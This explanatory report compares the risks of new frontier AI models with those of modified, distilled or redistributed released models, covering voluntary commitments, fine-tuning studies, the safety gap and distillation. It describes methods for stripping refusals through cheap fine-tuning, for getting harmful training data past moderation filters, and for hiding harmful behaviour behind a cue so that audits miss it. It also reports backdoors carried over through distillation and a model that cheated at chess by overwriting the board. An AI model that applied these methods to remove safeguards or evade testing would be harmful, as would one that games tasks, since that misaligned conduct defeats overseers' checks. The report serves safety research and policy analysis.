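# Risks from modifying and redistributing released AI models, compared with risks from new frontier models

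## Two sources of risk: new models and released ones

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of these abilities would also help a person break into a network or work towards a biological weapon. Companies and governments have mostly tried to manage this danger just before a developer releases a model that can do more than its predecessors. But after a model's release, other people can retrain it, train a different model on its answers, or pass on copies that the developer cannot recall. Any of these can give a dangerous ability to people who didn't have it before, even without a new frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest general capability of its time.

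### Weights, training and release

A model is a fixed mathematical design plus a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and the model's abilities depend on them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and change it.

Developers train a model in stages. During pretraining, they run it through trillions of words and word fragments of varied text and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), and developers find it difficult to remove a piece of that knowledge later. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of data or tasks. Developers use it to turn the pretrained model into a helpful assistant and to train it to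 refuse certain requests, such as how to make a nerve agent. Because refusals are added after pretraining, a model can refuse to share knowledge that its weights still contain. Anyone else who has a copy of the weights can also fine-tune the model.

Outsiders can use a closed model only through a website, an app or an API, which lets their programs send requests to computers run by the developer or a partner. The weights stay on those computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, the eight highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which compares models' capabilities, were all closed in October 2026, and open models were only a few months behind.

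People have good reasons to want open models. Businesses and researchers can run them on their own machines, retrain and combine them, and usually pay less. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Microsoft (2026) argued similarly in a letter on American AI policy that an open ecosystem is a way for Americans to control the technology they rely on. Open models also help safety research. Casper and colleagues point out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, independent researchers could examine the inside of a system close to the frontier.

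### A higher ceiling, or more hands

A new frontier model may do something that nobody could previously get a machine to do. When people alter or copy a released model, they often don't extend what machines can do, but they change who can use a given capability and what obstacles those users face.

Suppose a closed model is the first that can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Its developer discovers this in testing and adds filters and identity checks. Some months later, another company publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. An evaluator who looks only for unprecedented abilities has nothing to report, because the ability is not new. But anyone with suitable hardware can now use that ability without filters, which only a few of the first developer's staff could do before. The danger that the second release adds, which researchers call marginal risk, depends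 on what those people could already do by other means.

The two sources of risk are also related. NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the US Department of Commerce, concluded that the capabilities of closed models are good indicators of what open-weight models may do later. On that view, testing a frontier model is partly a way to get early warning about models that other companies will eventually release openly.

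A released model's capabilities can also increase after its release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from "post-training", the techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for a specific task or letting it use more computing power on each answer. These techniques are not limited to the original developer, so someone who downloads a model may end up with a more capable system than the one its developer tested.

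### Controls that end when the weights are public

Much of the safety of a closed model comes from controls outside the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes a typical set on its voluntary commitments page. Automated classifiers scan user inputs and model outputs and block content that looks harmful. Investigators look for abuse spread across several accounts and compare it with outside threat intelligence. Staff can restrict or remove accounts. Security professionals can apply for access to hacking-related functions that the company withholds from other users. Anthropic also phases its releases, usually starting with employees, then selected customers, then the public.

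These safeguards depend on the model running on computers that the developer controls. A developer can publish a filter alongside open weights, which Casper and colleagues think is worthwhile, but users can easily switch it off. The developer also cannot monitor requests that do not pass through its systems, and without accounts it cannot ban users or run customer checks.

Developers are much less able to correct a model once they have released its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues found was being downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models.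 The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version and make the faulty one harder to obtain by taking it down, but existing copies still work and their holders can keep sharing them.

When a developer releases a model's weights, the only safeguards that go with them are those from training, namely refusals and gaps in knowledge where the developer filtered the training data. Refusals are the weaker safeguard. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically aim only to make removing them onerous. They also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

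Closed models can also be misused and modified. Users can get them to misbehave with prompts known as jailbreaks, and thieves might steal their weights. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of closed models as a service, and several of the tampering experiments that Casper and colleagues cite used such services. But when the developer of a closed model learns of a problem, it can quickly change what every user gets. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall treats the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign of the limits of safeguards that rely on the developer in this way.

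### The if-then commitment

Many leading developers now have a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities require which protections. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These policies usually center on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to put certain protections in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

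Before a new model exists, the developer sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give meaningful help with producing chemical or biological weapons, and states what protection a model above it would need. The developer then tests the finished model against the threshold. A model below it can be released under ordinary safeguards. If the model is above it, the developer strengthens both deployment safeguards, which govern who may use the model and what it will do for them, and security, which protects the weights from theft. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which follows this procedure, in September 2023. Its thresholds now also cover misaligned AI systems (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings and the automation of research in key fields such as AI development.

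Such promises appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous future models will be, because they can still agree on what to do if a specific danger appears. In 2025, such promises led several companies to add safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But companies can rewrite their promises. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that Anthropic removed an explicit trigger for halting development, arguing that pausing alone could leave developers with weaker protections to set the pace.

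Public weights complicate both parts of a developer's commitment to test a model and add protections if it crosses a threshold. The developer tests the model before release, but someone who fine-tunes it a year later has made no such commitment and may not test the result. The developer can try to anticipate this by training its own model for harm before release and measuring the result, but it has to guess what methods and data others will have later. Most protections, such as account bans and monitoring, apply only to a company's own service and not to copies of the weights that it gives away. If the developer of an open-weight model finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it can either withhold the weights or publish them and rely on whatever protections training has built in.

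A system built around a developer's next model may or may not cover what others do with its previous one. That depends partly on what anyone can still do once copies are in circulation, and partly on which models each promise, as worded, applies to.

### The scope of the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made one of the earliest sets of such promises, agreeing to eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had sought. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House text of the commitments, limits those that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2.

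The clause narrows five of the eight commitments: red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), security of weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, markers for AI-generated sound and images, and public reports about what a model can do. The other three do not depend on particular models: sharing information about risks, research into societal harms, and building AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitment to share information expressly includes attempts to circumvent safeguards, so it relates more closely than the others to what outsiders do with a released model.

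CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out within days that the clause excluded systems no more capable than GPT-4. That left out a new open-weight model that only equalled GPT-4, as well as an existing model fine-tuned to stop refusing, since removing refusals does not make a model more powerful overall. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the clause covers many later models that are now unremarkable. If the frontier moves with time, the clause covers only models more capable than all earlier ones.

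The clause changed when eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI, signed in September 2023. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies the model-specific commitments to a signing company's models that are "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". This wording covers more models from companies behind the leaders, because a company's next flagship counts even if a rival has a stronger model. But a company could still publish the weights of an older model, or of a variant no stronger than its best model, without triggering those commitments.

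The commitment on weights has a similar limit. It protects "proprietary and unreleased" weights from theft and leaks. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calls weights the most essential part of an AI system and says companies should release them "only when intended and when security risks are considered". A company that considers the risks and then deliberately publishes its weights has met that standard, and the commitment sets no requirements for the copies that follow.

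The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground. Apple joined in July 2024. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody rescinded the commitments. In March 2025 Anthropic removed several of them from its website without notice. According to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, the company then told TechCrunch that it remained committed to them and would add a section showing where its work matched the commitments.

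The White House created no mechanism for checking whether companies kept their promises, so it is hard to establish how well they have done. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signers on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, and companies have reason to keep quiet about how they protect their weights. Some signers also develop few models of their own.

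Washington's newer arrangements are also aimed mainly at frontier developers. On September 29, 2026, Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord centres on independent audits and internal controls and leaves the industry to regulate itself. No Chinese developer signed, although Chinese companies make many of the most capable open-weight models.

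An order that Trump issued in June 2026 led to a separate federal framework for reviewing frontier models before wide deployment. The White House previewed the framework for selected technology companies but did not publish it, and Semafor reported that advocacy groups had written to demand its release. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models. Some of these companies feared being left out more than being reviewed, because customers might switch to closed models with government approval.

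## How fine-tuning changes what a model can and will do

Fine-tuning picks up where the developer's own training stopped. Someone collects examples, each pairing a request with the response they want, and a training program adjusts the weights until the model gives those responses a higher probability. If θ stands for the released model's weights, the program searches for a change Δ that makes this sum, taken over all the examples, as small as possible:

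−Σ log p(response | request; θ + Δ)

Here p is the probability that the altered model assigns to the wanted response. The sum covers only the training examples. If a travel company trains a model on its booking messages, the sum rewards good booking messages but has no term to preserve the model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent.

Some people fine-tune a model to remove its refusals on purpose, while others weaken them by accident when training the model for ordinary work. Fine-tuning on specialist material can also give a model new abilities, and connecting it to tools can have a similar effect. A test for lost refusals can easily miss new abilities, and vice versa.

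### Removing refusals on purpose

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove most of its refusals at very little cost. Qi, Zeng and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading closed model, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They got a similar result with Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to train a model to refuse, but the researchers needed only a tiny fraction of that number to undo the training. The altered models still performed well on ordinary tasks, so removing refusals this way need not make a model much less capable.

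*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that people can still remove safeguards within minutes, despite research on tamper-resistant safeguards, which take more effort to undo.

### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues also tested the effect of fine-tuning by someone who means no harm. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to answer questions about images. Training made one pass through each collection, with Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2. They then gave each model, before and after fine-tuning, 330 harmful instructions they had written, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst grade.

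| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Larger adjustments at each training step generally made the damage worse, but it also occurred under the recommended settings, which produced the Llama-2 losses in the table. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same problem under gentler settings. Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model, had drifted most in its tests. When the model was retrained more conservatively, every resulting version still complied significantly more often with adversarial prompts.

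*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) gives evidence against another possible explanation, that fine-tuning makes a model worse at everything, including refusing. After harmless training, the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from Kimi-Audio, a model that takes spoken input, rose by 53 percentage points. The model's accuracy on a test of general reasoning fell by only 5 points.

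Fine-tuning on ordinary business data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained several open chat models on 5,000 real messages from booking support, each with its reply. On average, the models gave a strong refusal to 42.6% of the adversarial prompts in a safety test before training, and to a single-digit percentage afterwards. The damage was greatest when they left customers' personal details in the messages.

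In all of these experiments, the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead studied models that other people had already published on Hugging Face. They compared eight relatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B with the two originals on 15 public benchmarks. On a 100-point scale for handling harmful requests, the Llama relatives scored 4.9 points worse than the original on average, while the Qwen relatives scored 0.7 points better.

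These averages are an imperfect measure of accidental loss. Han and Takahashi hand-picked the models from the better-documented ones and deliberately included some that their makers had trained to be unsafe. One of the eight Llama models is the raw pretrained version, which had never received the training that produces refusals. Without it, the average loss in that group falls to about 3.1 points. Results for individual models also varied widely. One Llama derivative scored 14 points worse than the original and another 6 points better. One Qwen derivative appeared 18 points safer, but it had also become much more likely to refuse harmless requests, so part of its apparent safety may just come from refusing more requests of every kind.

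Larger comparisons show the same inconsistency. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (April 2026) found that many of 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, improved on some safety tests but got worse on others. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts. Seven broke safety rules less often than their counterparts, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

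Accidental loss of safeguards is therefore sometimes large, and nobody can predict it from the kind of data alone, so anyone who fine-tunes a model has to test it again. The loss probably most affects people who use the resulting product in good faith, such as the pupils in Qi and colleagues' example of a tutoring chatbot whose operator trusts the original model's safety training. Someone seeking help with a weapon has less reason to look for an accidentally weakened model, because removing the refusals on purpose is so easy.

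### What changes inside the model

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why harmless data might weaken refusals. The model may forget part of its earlier training, or training it to be more helpful may work against training it to refuse. A more recent paper, *DataShield* (2026), supports a version of the second explanation. It found that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's perception of harm intact but makes the model more compliant overall.

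*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied fine-tuned models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. The probe scored each request on a scale where harmless requests sat at 0. Just before the models began to respond, the typical score was 0.62 for harmful requests they then refused and 0.39 for those they answered. Although the answered requests had moved well towards the harmless end, the probe could still separate them from harmless ones almost perfectly. Most of them were not requests that the original model had treated as borderline. The fine-tuned models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it had less effect on how they responded.

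If so, repairing an accidental loss may not require teaching the model about harm again. Han and Takahashi calculated a small correction from the original model's weights and added it to the published derivatives without further training. In the Llama group, it raised the safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the derivatives had lost. In the Qwen group, it also improved safety, but with a sharper trade-off against general ability and answering harmless requests. This kind of repair helps an organization that wants a safe model, but it doesn't address deliberate removal of refusals.

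### The safety gap

Developers mostly test a model with its safeguards in place. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, proposed testing it again with the safeguards removed. They call the difference in dangerous capability between the two versions the safety gap.

What they want to measure is a model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. A direct test would need real weapons questions with answers from experts, and publishing such a collection would itself be dangerous. The researchers therefore multiply two safer measurements:

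effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a benchmark of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, but they test knowledge close to what a weapon maker would need. Compliance is the share of requests the model answers from a separate set of 1,111 openly dangerous ones.

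Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and to Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Among the Llama models, accuracy on biology rose from around 55% for the smallest to around 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed these scores, but it raised compliance with the dangerous requests from under 5% in most models to as much as 95%.

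A simplified calculation shows why the gap widens with model size. Suppose that both the smallest and the largest Llama comply 5% of the time with their safeguards intact and 95% of the time with them stripped. The small model's score rises from 0.55 × 0.05, or about 0.03, to 0.55 × 0.95, or about 0.52. The large model's score rises from about 0.04 to about 0.81. The two models look almost equally safe when intact, although the large one becomes much more dangerous when stripped. In the actual results, too, the scores of intact models stayed roughly flat as size increased, so an evaluator who tested only those models would have seen almost no sign of the growing danger. One exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which complied much more often than the other Llamas even with its safeguards intact.

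The measure is crude. Random guessing would get a quarter of the four-option questions right, so 55% accuracy represents less knowledge than it may seem to. The product might also overstate the danger, if a model is worse at answering a dangerous question in full than at picking the right option on a harmless one. The evidence comes from only two model families, both released in 2024 with fairly ordinary safeguards. The basic pattern still seems likely to hold wherever larger models know more and their safety depends on refusals.

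Removing safeguards does not always make a model less useful. Dombrowski and colleagues tried two techniques. One lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The other had little effect on quality.

Developers could measure the gap themselves before publishing weights, for instance with a worst-case fine-tuning test, which involves training the model to be as dangerous as possible. In mid-2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested the safety of their open models with the safeguards removed.

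### Adding abilities

The safety gap concerns knowledge a model already has, but fine-tuning can also add new knowledge. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that published weights let people give a model new capabilities without the huge expense of pretraining, and that technical progress was making this even cheaper.

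Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model by training a much smaller set of additional numbers instead of changing every weight. With GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of values to train by a factor of about ten thousand, with little apparent loss of performance. Combining LoRA with less precise storage of the weights cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15. Groups can also divide the work. If one group trains a model in a particular language and another trains the same base model for a task, they can merge the results into a model that performs the task in that language.

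Chan and colleagues worried that falling fine-tuning costs would help small groups planning, for example, a chemical attack. They recognized that cheaper fine-tuning would also help defenders, but concluded that it would help attackers more. They based this conclusion on reasoning about costs and incentives, not on measurements, and noted that the models of 2023 did not appear useful for such attacks. By 2025 this was less reassuring, because several companies could no longer rule out that their new models would help novices with biological weapons.

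The evidence is more direct for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite open-weight language models that people had fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

However, specialist training can weaken a model's general abilities. In Han and Takahashi's audit, both groups of published derivatives scored more than 9 points lower than their originals on general knowledge and reasoning. These were very small models, and larger ones may lose less. Still, a person who trains a model for one purpose may well make it worse at the planning and problem-solving that a complicated project also requires. Fine-tuning on worked examples also requires good examples, which may be scarce or secret for the most dangerous subjects.

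Reinforcement learning avoids part of that difficulty. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The trainer needs a way to recognize success but does not have to supply the answers. This works best when a computer can check the attempts, for example by running code to see whether it passes a test.

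People can also make a released model more capable without changing its weights. They can give it a web browser, let it run programs, or add software, known as scaffolding, that breaks a long job into steps and feeds the results back to the model. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others showing that tools and scaffolding can significantly improve a model using a small fraction of the computing power needed for pretraining.

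### Why thresholds based on training compute miss these changes

Some rules for powerful AI apply once a model's training has used more than a certain amount of compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations. A standard approximation gives that number:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes roughly four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula includes only those.

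Take a model with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data, which someone later fine-tunes on 50 million tokens:

Pretraining: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

Fine-tuning: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The fine-tuning takes about three millionths as much compute as the pretraining. A single chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for a modern data-center chip, would need under seven hours for the fine-tuning and more than 200 years for the pretraining, assuming it could hold each job in memory.

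A compute threshold high enough to single out frontier models will not detect fine-tuning of this size. The best-known legal threshold, in the EU's AI Act, is 10²⁵ operations. The model above starts below that, and someone would have to repeat this fine-tuning about 740,000 times to exceed it. Deliberately removing refusals can take far less data than 50 million tokens, and adding tools takes no training compute.

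Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Fine-tuning a model on 50 million tokens of recipes takes the same number of operations as fine-tuning it on 50 million tokens chosen to make it dangerous. A threshold low enough to cover the dangerous case would also cover many harmless projects, and regulators still could not use the operation count to tell which projects were dangerous. As Gomes writes, the modifications that matter most "fall below the line of regulatory visibility."

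Compute still has some use as a trigger. Gomes accepts that compute thresholds partly work, because they can identify the developers of the most advanced models. The safety gap is another reason to keep them, since the size of the original model gives some indication of how dangerous it would be with its safeguards removed. A rule that used compute to select models, and required testing them without safeguards, would cover some of the risk from later changes in advance. It would be less help with abilities that someone adds afterwards. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because it requires the model to generate a great many attempts, and the largest runs can use enough compute to be noticeable.

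### Fine-tuning sold as a service

The developer of a closed model can let customers fine-tune it without giving them the weights. A customer uploads training data, the developer runs the training on its own computers, and the customer sends requests to the fine-tuned model through an API. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon among the companies that offered some way of fine-tuning their models or had announced plans to.

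The provider can screen the data before training, but in 2023 this worked badly. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful training examples through OpenAI's standard moderation tool, it flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. The fine-tuning service's own filter flagged none. GPT-4, used as a judge, recognized all 100 as harmful, so better screening was clearly possible. But a second data set, with nothing openly harmful in it, got past every filter they tried, including GPT-4. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that some examples weaken refusals without containing anything harmful, and that these can evade such detection entirely.

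A provider can also add examples of refusals to each customer's fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues did this while fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, the rate of harmful answers after training fell from 31.8% to around 20%, but this was still well above the 5.5% rate before any fine-tuning.

The provider can test the fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that inspects the training data, compares the new model with the original, and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. In one example using Alpaca data, harmful responses rose from 5.33% to 7.33%, and the agent judged the risk minimal. Testing is less reliable when the customer expects it. Qi and colleagues produced a model that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% of the same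 requests when they contained a hidden cue.

Gomes uses the vulnerability of closed models to argue against restricting open weights. Qi and colleagues removed the refusals of both a closed model and an open one, so if a government limited only the publication of weights, people could still remove the refusals of closed models. Gomes also expects restrictions to push some users towards informal channels and foreign providers, where there is less oversight, and would rather place controls in the hardware that trains and runs models. Henderson and colleagues had drawn a more limited conclusion in 2024. They thought fine-tuning services brought the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, and that policymakers should pay more attention to how people use models than to whether the weights are public.

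Refusals are fragile, but the argument understates what a provider can do after they fail. A provider that hosts a fine-tuned model can still apply filters, monitor use, ban accounts and shut the model down. Nobody can reliably shut down a model whose weights have been downloaded.

Recent changes at OpenAI show how much control a host keeps over fine-tuned models. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers on May 7, 2026, and its remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will stop working when OpenAI retires their base models, and it is due to retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's notice does not present these changes as a safety measure. In a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one user complained that the money spent on training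 would be wasted. The same user noted that customers could fine-tune only variants of GPT-4.1 and, with reinforcement learning, o4-mini. The service therefore did not let customers alter OpenAI's newest models.

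## How distillation passes capabilities to other models

In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and improves another, the student, by training it to produce similar outputs. The developer needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so a closed model can be a teacher too.

Frontier developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for their customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The controversy is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission, and about which safeguards the student model then lacks.

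### From the teacher's answers to the student's weights

The developer picks a skill and gathers prompts that require it, like programming problems. A program sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the replies, including any reasoning the teacher outputs. The developer throws away poor replies, such as code that fails its tests, and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. Reuters found the project while reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an investigation, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters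 that the method is attractive because a team pays once for a difficult answer and can then train on it repeatedly.

A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers, and the scores can guide reinforcement learning. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had given Claude grading tasks whose scores could serve this purpose. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts, so it is less limited by what the teacher wrote.

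### The two training losses

If the developer has only the teacher's text, it uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss from the previous section, with the teacher's answers as the wanted responses. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the student's loss is:

text loss = −Σₙ log q(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here q is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

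The teacher's text leaves out most of what the teacher calculated. At every step a model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. A developer who can see all these probabilities, p, can train the student to match them. The usual loss at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise:

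D(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the prompt is "The likeliest cause of this fever is" and only three next words are possible. Using natural logarithms:

| Next word | Teacher, p | Student, q | p × log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| infection | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.392 |
| inflammation | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| heatstroke | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.110 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.201 |

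The divergence is 0.201, and training lowers it by moving all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the developer has only one saved answer, "infection", the text loss is −log 0.4, or 0.916. Training on that answer raises the student's probability for "infection" towards 100% but gives the student no information about whether inflammation is more likely than heatstroke.

If many answers to the same prompt were saved, seven in ten would contain "infection", two "inflammation" and one "heatstroke". The average text loss would then be 1.003, which is the divergence plus a constant of 0.802 that depends only on the teacher. Both methods therefore train the student toward the same result, but training on text takes more data.

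Anyone with an open-weight model can record all its output probabilities. Services for closed models usually return text with few or no probabilities, so people who distill these models rely mostly on text.

In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each position. The student is therefore corrected on its own mistakes, which may never appear in text the teacher generates. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses a version that swaps p and q in the formula. The swapped formula gives 0.227 in the fever example and penalizes the student most for favoring words to which the teacher gives low probability.

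### What the student gets

A student model usually gains part of its teacher's ability. According to AsiaOne, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system, but it does not reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily could become dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

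The teacher's filters, monitoring and account bans stay on its developer's computers. The student learns the teacher's refusals only if the student's developer leaves examples of them in the training data, and a developer who wants a compliant model can easily delete those examples. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain safeguards, but it gives no measurements. The student's developer may also train its own refusals into the model.

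Qi and colleagues weakened Llama-2's refusals by fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a dataset with answers written by an OpenAI model. This was in effect a small distillation, so distilling ordinary skills can weaken refusals that the student model already had.

The teacher's filters have some effect on the student. If a filter blocks answers about nerve agents, those answers never reach the training data. But the campaigns Anthropic described in February 2026 targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning (the ability to plan and carry out long tasks). A developer cannot block these without making its product useless, and someone could later combine these general abilities with dangerous knowledge from elsewhere.

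### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can pick up traits that appear nowhere in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered the results to remove any trace of the trait. A student model trained on the numbers began to name owls as its favorite animal.

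This probably happens because a trait slightly changes many of a model's probabilities, including how likely it is to produce particular numbers. If the student started from the same weights as the teacher, training on the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights in a similar direction, so it acquires the trait too.

More serious traits than a preference for animals can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in a text, which language models do badly. They then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, after removing anything about counting or spelling. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

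In another of their experiments, the teacher model cheated at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the board position. Student models trained on its lists of numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

They also transferred a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a particular cue. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on 90,000 number lists with the teacher's probabilities, students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's name or no name. Without the probabilities, the researchers needed 4.5 million lists, and the rate peaked at 17%.

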